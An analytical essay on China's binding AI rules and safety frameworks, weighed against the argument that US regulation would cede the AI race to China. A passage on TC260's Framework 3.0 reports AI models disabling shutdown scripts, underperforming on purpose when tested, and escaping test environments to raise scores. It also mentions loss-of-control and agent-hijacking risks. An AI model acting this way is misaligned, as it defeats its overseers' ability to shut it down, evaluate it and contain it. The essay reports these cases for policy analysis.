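# China's AI rules and the argument that regulation loses the AI race

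## The race argument and what China's rules can test

The race argument is the claim that the United States should reject limits on artificial intelligence (AI) because they would hand the lead in the technology to China. In 2026 American politicians used it against measures as different as a testing programme for new models and a halt to AI development. China itself has brought binding rules on AI into force since 2022. These are laws and regulations that companies must obey or face penalties. Since 2024 a Chinese standards committee has also published safety frameworks, which are official guidance that lists AI risks and countermeasures without creating legal duties.

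Critics of the race argument cite this record against it. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in China's AI industry at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that competition and regulation are compatible, since Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones while working under heavier rules.

### Four premises

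Written out in full, the race argument runs as follows.

1. US rules slow US developers.
2. China will not accept comparable limits on its own developers.
3. The United States therefore loses its lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks that the rules reduce.

From these it follows that the United States should reject the rules.

Premise 3 follows from the first two only if the slowing is large enough to use up the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that US developers are six months ahead and that both countries otherwise advance at the same pace. A rule that holds each new model back for 30 days before release makes every model a month late, but the delays do not accumulate, and five months of lead remain. (Inside the company the lead may not shrink at all, because the developer can keep using the finished model while it waits.) A rule that cuts the pace of US research by a tenth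 shrinks the lead by a tenth of a month every month, so the lead runs out after five years. The word "slow" in premise 1 covers both a fixed delay and a lower speed.

Some people who worry about AI rather than about regulation make a variant of the argument. The journalist Derek Thompson often hears it in conversations about AI safety and sets it out in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026): America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; so America can't. Premise 1 needs no defence in this version, since a slowdown slows developers by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 2.

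Both versions rely on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. In the AI version, each country would rank the outcomes from best to worst as follows: race while the other slows, both slow, both race, slow while the other races. Given that ranking, a country does better by racing whether its rival races or slows. "Slow while the other races" comes last because of premise 4. Someone who thinks an all-out race carries a high risk of catastrophe, such as mass harm from AI-assisted weapons or from loss of human control over AI, might swap the last two outcomes. The best response to a racing rival would then be to slow down.

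Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma dynamic is real, but that he doubts the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could disable its rival's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep it in permanent subservience. He said people who work on nuclear security have a very hard time accepting that idea. His doubt concerns premise 4 and does not rest on anything in China's rules.

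### The argument in use

In May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony, President Trump cancelled the first version of an executive order on AI and gave the race argument in its shortest form. In remarks quoted by Sheehan, he told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead." That covers premises 1 and 3 but not the other two. On 2 June he signed what Sheehan describes as a slightly slimmed-down version, which asks only for voluntary testing before release. So the draft he cancelled was probably not a heavy burden either, though he rejected it for fear of losing the lead.

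House Speaker Mike Johnson made a much broader objection, warning on 13 September that "China will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, he told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development, "because then we will lose our edge to China", and that companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). In the same remarks, though, he called for independent auditors and for transparency from developers. It is unclear whether he wanted a law to require either, but he clearly did not think auditing would make the United States lose its edge, so even in his view premise 1 is not true of every rule.

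Senate Majority Leader John Thune, also a Republican, went further that same day. *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026), a Deseret News report, quotes him as saying that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". Thune was rejecting premise 1 outright for the rules he had in mind.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the clearest case for premise 4. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If that is literally true, no reduction in risk could justify giving up the lead, which settles the comparison in premise 4. Bessent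 does not seem to hold the view that strictly. A week later, according to a Reuters account relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they create, while insisting that the country stay ahead of China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

Nobody in this series of statements argues for premise 2, and the administration's own diplomacy is hard to reconcile with it. American and Chinese delegations were already discussing AI guardrails in Beijing in May. Bessent said at the time that Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On that view, the US lead helps get China to accept limits, rather than giving a reason to assume China never will. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a direct channel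 for their governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and by November Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), carried by ChinaTechNews.

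An alert channel and shared test methods do not limit what either country may build, so they are weak evidence against premise 2. There is also some evidence for it. The Chinese commentators Qi interviewed in September treated both American talk of slowing down and American refusals to slow down as ways of holding China back. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, said, "No company will actually slow down." A state newspaper chooses its experts, and their views may not be the government's. But if officials in Beijing share these views, a joint slowdown will be hard to negotiate. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and the most prominent advocate of slowing down, said the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was the possibility that China would not follow.

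### What the Chinese record can test

China's rules bear on the first three premises. For premise 1 they offer an analogy, since Chinese AI companies had to satisfy a regulator and one can ask whether that slowed them. The analogy is imperfect because American companies have different courts, different investors and far more computing power. The evidence on premise 2 is more direct, because the premise is about what limits China will accept and the rules are limits it has accepted. Whether the premise holds then depends on what counts as "comparable". For premise 3, the record shows the gap between the two countries over several years in which one of them had binding AI rules.

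China's rules cannot test premise 4, which compares the harm of a Chinese lead with the harm of the risks that US rules would reduce. A filing requirement in Beijing does not show how large either harm would be. A defender of the race argument could fairly reply that Chinese censorship duties show what kind of AI China would spread around the world if it led, but they do not show how bad that would be compared with, for instance, an engineered pandemic. Someone who agrees with Bessent about the stakes can therefore accept every fact about Chinese regulation without changing position.

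Critics of the race argument draw two separate inferences from the record, often together. The first is that China does bind its own companies, which counts against premise 2. Anyone can check this by reading the rules and seeing what happens to companies that ignore them. The second is that binding those companies did not make China lose the race, which counts against premises 1 and 3. This is a causal claim, so establishing it requires knowing or guessing how Chinese companies would have done without the rules, and they might have done even better.

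The first inference can hold while the second fails, because the rules may have slowed companies down, with talent and engineering more than making up for it. The strength of the second inference also depends on how well the first holds up. If the Chinese rules turned out to be light, or if officials seldom enforced them, it would be no surprise that companies did well under them, and we could learn little from their success about how much serious regulation holds companies back.

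### Service rules and development rules

It also depends on whether the rules regulate services or development. Service rules govern what companies may offer to the public and how, while development rules govern which models companies may train, how fast, or under what safeguards, even if those models are never released.

China's 2023 regulation on generative AI governs services offered to the public. According to Sheehan, it requires producers to register their models with the government and test them extensively before releasing them to the public. It also affects development, because companies must screen their training data, but a company that trains a model and keeps it for its own research falls outside the regulation. The moratorium that Johnson rejected would regulate development itself, including models that are never released.

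A service rule delays or reshapes products, which can reduce revenue and, in turn, later research. A development rule acts on capability itself, and some development rules are meant to slow it. One example is pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time), which several heads of US labs proposed in 2026. Premise 1 is true by design for such a rule, so China's experience with chatbot licensing could not refute it. Whether premise 1 holds for service rules is an open empirical question. Trump and Johnson both invoked competition from China, but one was opposing tests before release and the other a halt to development, so evidence that answers the first argument may not answer the second.

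### How China makes AI rules

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. It is both a state agency and a Communist Party office, because it shares its staff with the office of a party cyberspace commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Its role in AI grew out of its older work controlling online content. Other ministries, including those for industry and public security, often co-sign its rules.

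Much of the detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the CAC's guidance. It mainly produces technical standards, which specify in detail how companies are to meet general legal duties. Companies and researchers help shape these standards alongside officials, as Sheehan notes, so regulated firms influence what compliance means in practice.

Chinese instruments differ a good deal in legal force, and English-language accounts often run them together.

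| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; can set heavy penalties | Cybersecurity Law (in force since 2017) |
| Ministry-level measures or provisions | CAC, often with other ministries | Binding; can set only limited penalties of their own | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) |
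| Mandatory national standard | State standards authorities | Binding | Standard for labelling AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended national standard | State standards authorities, with TC260 drafting | Voluntary on paper | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Guidance | TC260 and other bodies | None | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) |

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws and above ministry-level measures. Most AI-specific rules are ministry-level measures. As of June 2026, China had no comprehensive AI law like the EU's. Sheehan reports that officials describe their approach as "small, fast, flexible", meaning that they issue a narrow rule on one problem, then reuse its tools in the next rule.

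A document's formal legal status is an imperfect guide to what companies must do in practice. A recommended standard is not binding by itself, but a company that wants to launch a chatbot must complete a filing, registering the model with the CAC and submitting supporting documents and test results. The officials who review the filing can judge it against the standard, so a voluntary standard may in effect be compulsory for anyone who wants approval. However, a safety framework is not law just because an official body published it. TC260's framework discusses loss of human control over AI, but companies can disregard those passages without breaking any rule.

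Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, national security and cybersecurity, and in the titles of the Cybersecurity Law and the AI Safety Governance Framework. An *anquan* assessment of a chatbot may look for politically forbidden answers, leaks of personal data, help with weapons, or some mixture of these, and a reader can't tell which from the word alone. An American who reads that China requires "AI safety testing" may picture tests for catastrophic risk, when the required test is largely about censorship.

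## What China's binding AI rules require

Four main sets of AI rules from the CAC and its partner ministries took effect between March 2022 and September 2025. They cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content. The filing that chatbot companies now complete grew out of a registry regulators designed with news feeds in mind.

### From news feeds to deepfakes

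The provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover online services that use algorithms to choose what people see, set prices or schedule work. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces them to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, whose news apps used algorithms to decide what users read. The party saw this as a threat to its control of public debate. Platforms must therefore "uphold mainstream value orientations", and their staff must adjust lists of trending topics by hand to reflect government priorities. While officials were drafting the text, journalists and academics documented how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous work, so the final version also protects workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. The provisions also give users the right to switch recommendations off.

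The provisions also created the algorithm registry, an online database of algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means they can shape what many people think or get them to act together. The company behind such an algorithm must assess its security and tell regulators how it trained and deployed the algorithm and which datasets it trained it on. The public sees a shortened version of the filing. Companies have ten working days after launch to file, so the registry initially required notice rather than permission. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can stop it from posting new information and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), a trivial amount for a firm of ByteDance's size.

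Deepfakes prompted the next set of rules, the deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023. According to Sheehan, the technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a less alarming name. The provisions apply to services that use algorithms to generate or alter text, voices, images or video online. Providers must file with the algorithm registry, keep the output within the censorship rules, register users under their real names, and conspicuously label anything that might mislead the public. The provisions leave fines and other penalties to other laws. Regulators finalised them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They already covered most generative AI, but the CAC published a draft regulation specifically for generative AI in April 2023.

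### The Interim Measures for generative AI

The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

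Article 4 of *China: Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, requires output to "adhere to core socialist values". It bans content that subverts state power, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography, along with "false and harmful information". Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its chatbot's text as a producer of online content, much as a publisher would be. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, delete it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

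Other duties cover training. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information or have another legal basis for using it. They must take "effective measures" to improve the quality of their data and to prevent discrimination, write clear rules for data annotators, and spot-check their work. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how its staff annotated it.

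Article 17 requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 recommendation provisions. The wording is almost the same as in the registry's original scope, but filing, which had been a notice after launch, was becoming a licence to launch. Sun and Zeng write in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that by 4 September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly completed filings and "received approval" to serve the public.

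These requirements do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports exempting both internal use and the supply of models between such organisations. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, use it to speed up its own research and license it to an industrial customer without filing anything under the Measures. The Measures do not limit how capable a model may be, and the data duties affect development only because most developers eventually want to launch publicly.

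The exemption was missing from the April draft, which was stricter in several other ways too. The draft required providers to ensure that training data and output were "true and accurate", which Sheehan called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. In the final text, providers need only work to improve accuracy. Sun and Zeng list more concessions:

- The draft gave companies three months to make sure that a model could not produce the same illegal content again. The final text sets no deadline.
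- The draft banned providers from profiling users on the basis of what they typed, and the final text does not.
- The draft allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, and the final text drops them.

The CAC issued the draft alone but issued the final Measures with six other agencies, including the ministries that promote science and industry. Sun and Zeng think feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime probably explains several of the changes to the draft. If so, the rule that critics of the race argument cite most often was a compromise with the industry it regulates.

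Dropping the fines mattered less than it may seem. Under Article 21, regulators first apply the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which carry their own fines. For breaches those laws don't cover, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to fix the problem. In serious cases they can suspend the service, which a chatbot company would surely find worse than a 100,000 yuan fine.

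### The test behind the filing

A duty to avoid discriminatory or subversive output is hard to enforce without a limit on how much is acceptable. TC260 set one in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. Companies that file are to assess themselves against this document and submit the report. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that has been in force since 1 November 2025 and keeps the core numbers. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which are among China's leading developers, all helped draft this standard, which their own models must pass.

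The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven the rights of other people, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive uses like medical information. A company builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. The bank includes at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks.

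| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96 percent clean |
| Training data, by software | 10 percent of each type | 98 percent clean |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90 percent clean |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90 percent clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
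| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5 percent refused |

The 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes bad answers. A company can't pass by adding a strict filter to a model that often gives bad answers, though it may use a filter after launch to catch the remaining tenth. The bank of questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot has to discuss these subjects within the official limits, so one that declines to discuss anything political would fail.

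Political censorship is only part of the test. It must include at least 450 questions on discrimination and 400 on "socialist core values", a group that covers terrorism and pornography as well as subversion. But the list of 31 risks doesn't mention help with building weapons or a model escaping human control. TC260-003 had one sentence on such dangers, which told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or replicate itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for them, and the 2025 standard omits the sentence.

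It is less certain how strictly officials apply the numbers. The 90 percent mark is one of the standard's main requirements, but the sample sizes and refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods. The translators of the English version, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter parts can be enforced because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

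### A chatbot from training data to launch

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai wants to train a text chatbot from scratch and offer it to the public. Its results are invented, but the thresholds come from the standard.

1. The company samples each data source before collecting from it. On one web forum, 8 percent of the sampled posts contain illegal or "unhealthy" material. The limit is 5 percent, so the forum is out. The company checks every remaining source again after collection.

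2. It filters all its data, using classifiers and a list of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates weekly. Then its staff read 4,000 random items, of which no more than 160 may be bad.

3. It trains the model. The Measures don't require official approval for the training run, and the engineers can start using the finished model internally the same day.

4. It puts 1,000 questions from its bank to the model and gets 880 clean answers, which is a fail. After some fine-tuning the model gives 930. But it has become too timid, and refuses 24 of 300 questions that it should answer. The limit is 15, so the engineers have to adjust it again.

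5. It writes up the results, clause by clause. Under TC260-003, three people sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The company submits its filing through the local branch of the CAC, and the national office completes it.

6. It launches, with the model's name and filing number on display. From then on it must label output, monitor what users type, handle complaints, and test the model again after any major update.

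A company that builds an app on another company's filed model only needs to register with the local CAC office, which is a much shorter process. TC260-003 requires the underlying model to have a filing, so the company can't use a foreign model that nobody has filed in China.

In this example, the rules add work at nearly every stage, but the company must wait for an official only between finishing the model and launching it to the public.

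### Visible and hidden labels

The deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures both required labels but did not specify what they should look like. The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, set those specifications. They implement duties from the three earlier instruments and cover both the services that generate content and the platforms that distribute it, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that officials fear faked pictures, clips and voices will deceive people and make fraud easier.

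A visible label tells the audience that AI made the content. According to the law firm CMS, it can be a line of text, a symbol or, in a recording, an audio cue. A hidden label in the file's metadata names or encodes the service that produced the file so that officials can trace it. A mandatory standard sets the label formats.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label in the metadata. If platforms find the label, they must mark the post as AI-generated. If they don't, they must mark it as possibly generated when the user declares it to be AI-made, and as suspected when their own systems detect traces of AI. These fallbacks matter because taking a screenshot is enough to lose the metadata. The measures leave penalties to existing laws.

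Officials enforce these rules. In November 2025, Digital Policy Alert recorded warnings, correction orders and removals from app stores over missing labels. In February 2026, regulators penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). Those figures look small next to the total output, since Xinhua reported that people in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, but nobody knows how many of those clips lacked labels.

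The most prominent case came on 28 April 2026, when the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the image and video generator Jimeng AI, and Catbox, an app for chatting with virtual characters. Inspectors had found that none of them labelled AI content effectively. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections and issued warnings. They also imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible, according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026). Neither Jiang nor Xinhua mentions a fine or a suspension. The case shows that the CAC will publicly discipline one of the country's largest technology companies, though the effect on ByteDance itself was probably modest.

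By early September, a broader campaign against AI misuse had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, impersonation and content harmful to minors, among other things, so these figures are a poor measure of labelling enforcement.

### Filed services and the newer rules

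By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions that use a filed model, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Filings rose by about a quarter and registrations by 60 percent. The requirement applies to far more than a handful of large chatbots, and it has not stopped large numbers of new services from reaching the market. The totals count only successes, so they don't show how many applicants gave up, failed or are still waiting.

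Rules on companion chatbots have been in force since 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but exempt customer service bots, work assistants and study tools without such interaction. Providers must remind users that they are talking to an AI, and must repeat the reminder in a pop-up or similar form when a user seems to be becoming dependent, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, reports that the rules ban emotional manipulation and content that encourages self-harm, and again require security assessments and algorithm filing. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives. Zhang and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, add that a service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send its assessment to the provincial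 regulator.

The rules exclude general-purpose chatbots unless they offer continuing emotional interaction. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, the legal commentator Zhang Ying (2026) doubts that this boundary will hold, because people can become just as dependent on a general-purpose chatbot as on one the rules cover.

The rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are at an earlier stage. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with agents already installed. It uses the ministry's existing approval process for telecoms equipment and adds risk assessment and controls on what an agent may access. App developers are to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. The official announcement gave no date for the notice to take effect, as reported in Zhou (2026), *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. The same month, 20 organisations including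 Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a pact on agents. Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) describes the pact as self-regulation, so it is not legally binding.

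## Does China regulate AI more than the United States?

In June 2026 Sheehan wrote that China had maintained "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for four years. He counted more than half a dozen binding national rules. He judged that complying with either version of Trump's testing order, or any other American proposal under serious consideration, would be far less burdensome than complying with China's rules.

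China regulates AI more than the United States on most measures, but not on catastrophic risk. "Extensive" and "burdensome" are separate measures, and neither covers everything "regulates more" could mean. A country can have many rules that require little, or be strict about political speech and lax about weapons.

### Rules, approvals and content

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. Congress has passed no general AI law. The nearest American equivalent to China's content rules is probably the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove sexual images, real or AI-generated, posted without the subject's consent.

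Counting rules exaggerates the difference, though. The Chinese rules overlap considerably, and several of them lead to the same filing or the same label. American AI companies also have to obey state laws, and general laws on copyright, consumer protection and product liability that never mention AI. A court applying those laws can award damages far above the 100,000 yuan maximum fine in China's recommendation rules. Counting technical standards is even less informative. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that China had written nearly 200 "key standards" for AI by August, but that total does not separate mandatory standards from recommended ones, or safety standards from the rest.

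The two countries differ much more in what companies must do before release. A Chinese company can't launch a public chatbot until the CAC has completed its filing. Trump's June order invites developers of powerful new models to let the government test them for 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft he cancelled. An American start-up can release a small chatbot without asking anyone for permission.

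Much of what the CAC checks before release is content, however, so scoring China separately on "approval before release" and "control of content" partly counts the same thing twice. The First Amendment would stop Congress from copying most of the political tests. Without those tests, China's requirements on training data, discrimination, labelling and companion chatbots would together still go well beyond US federal law, but the difference would be much smaller than Sheehan's phrase suggests.

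### Three versions of a safety framework

China's binding rules contain no test for catastrophic risk. The main official document on the subject is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not law. It has appeared in three versions, one each September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), version 1.0, sets out principles, classifies risks, and proposes technical countermeasures, wider governance measures, and guidelines for developers, service providers and users. It separates inherent risks from application risks. Inherent risks come from the technology's models, data and computing systems, and include hallucinations and poisoned training data. Application risks come from how people use the technology, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The framework counts foreign export controls on chips as an inherent safety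 risk, which shows how broad the word *anquan* is.

Two of the application risks are catastrophic. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommended keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets and tracing what people use AI systems for. TC260 addressed loss of control in one sentence at the end of the classification, saying that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans".

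Version 2.0, released in September 2025, kept the overall structure and added a class of derivative risks, or AI's indirect effects on society, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, including the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version.

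Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, pick out several changes of substance:

- **Open models.** Chinese developers publish many models that anyone can download and modify. TC260 now warned that a defect in such a model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. Its countermeasure was merely to assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.
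- **Weapons knowledge.** TC260 warned that terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge through models that look up outside documents while answering. One proposed remedy was to exclude sensitive data from training, which version 1.0 had already recommended.
- **Jobs.** The first version had mentioned employment only vaguely. The second predicted a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor".
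- **Risk grading.** TC260 proposed grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely they use them. It wanted regulators in each sector to adapt the grades to their own field.

Loss of control also became more prominent. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 made preventing it one of its governing principles and described a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might gather resources, replicate and seek power. Sheehan and Singer add that the proposed safeguards included circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and that humans were to keep the final decision at critical stages.

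By the time TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), some of this had been observed, not just forecast. TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn to optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. A box on unexpected behaviour cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

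Version 3.0 also gives much more space to agents. TC260 warns that they may misuse permissions, pursue a hijacked goal, call a poisoned tool, or act on a corrupted memory. A separate appendix covers how to manage these risks. In the opening principles, TC260 now promises timely action on threats to human survival, which the same principle in version 1.0 did not mention. It also calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risk, and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

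Yet on the same page TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and asks regulators to give new technology room for mistakes to be made and corrected. Version 1.0, two years earlier, also put innovation first, although TC260's account of the dangers has since become far more detailed and alarming.

According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control but thinks this is unlikely in the near term, so it ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance.

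### From guidance to obligation

A reader could dismiss the frameworks as diplomacy, since TC260 published each of them in English as well as Chinese. Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic. The CAC guided the work, Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to version 2.0, and the release came during a Chinese cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the week after. Their stronger evidence is what happened to version 1.0:

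1. In September 2024 TC260 published the framework.
2. In January 2025 it issued a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out.
3. By September 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI content, were finished and in force.

Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but expect China to turn guidance into binding requirements much faster.

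This is good evidence that the route exists, but weaker evidence that measures on catastrophic risk will follow it. Labelling was already a legal duty before TC260 wrote the first framework, and the CAC had its own reasons to want a standard for it. The 2025 security standard for generative AI, which took effect after version 2.0 came out, dropped its predecessor's only sentence on catastrophic risks. If TC260 had wanted every chatbot developer to test for them, that standard would have been the obvious place to require it.

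A framework can also influence regulators without becoming a standard. In a state television interview that appears in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. A company might therefore be unwise to ignore it.

China has come closest to regulating loss of control in its guidance on AI agents, which the CAC and two other agencies issued in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first document to treat agents as a subject in their own right. According to The Straits Times, the agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, named "operational loss of control" as a risk, and said that users should keep the final say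 over an agent's decisions. But they issued the document as "implementation opinions", policy guidance that ranks below ministry-level measures.

More regulation may follow. In July Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models, although the concerns Chen (2026) mentions in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are data leaks and hallucinations. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Wang also promised safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The NDRC had already promised in July to speed up the law, IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported, and the justice minister had made a similar promise in the spring.

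The repeated promises of a comprehensive law include neither a timetable nor details of what the law would require. The life-cycle standards may matter more. A life cycle normally includes training, so the standards could become China's first real rules on AI development, or they could just restate the existing checks on training data. At the same briefing, Wang pointed to several AI safety incidents around the world in 2026 and called for countries to develop safety standards together, according to Sina Finance. His remarks at least suggest that officials were concerned with more than censorship.

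### American law on catastrophic risk

In the United States, binding duties on catastrophic risk come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only frontier models. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these large developers.

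SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model helping someone make weapons or evading its developer's control. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. China's Interim Measures, by contrast, exempt models that a company keeps for itself.

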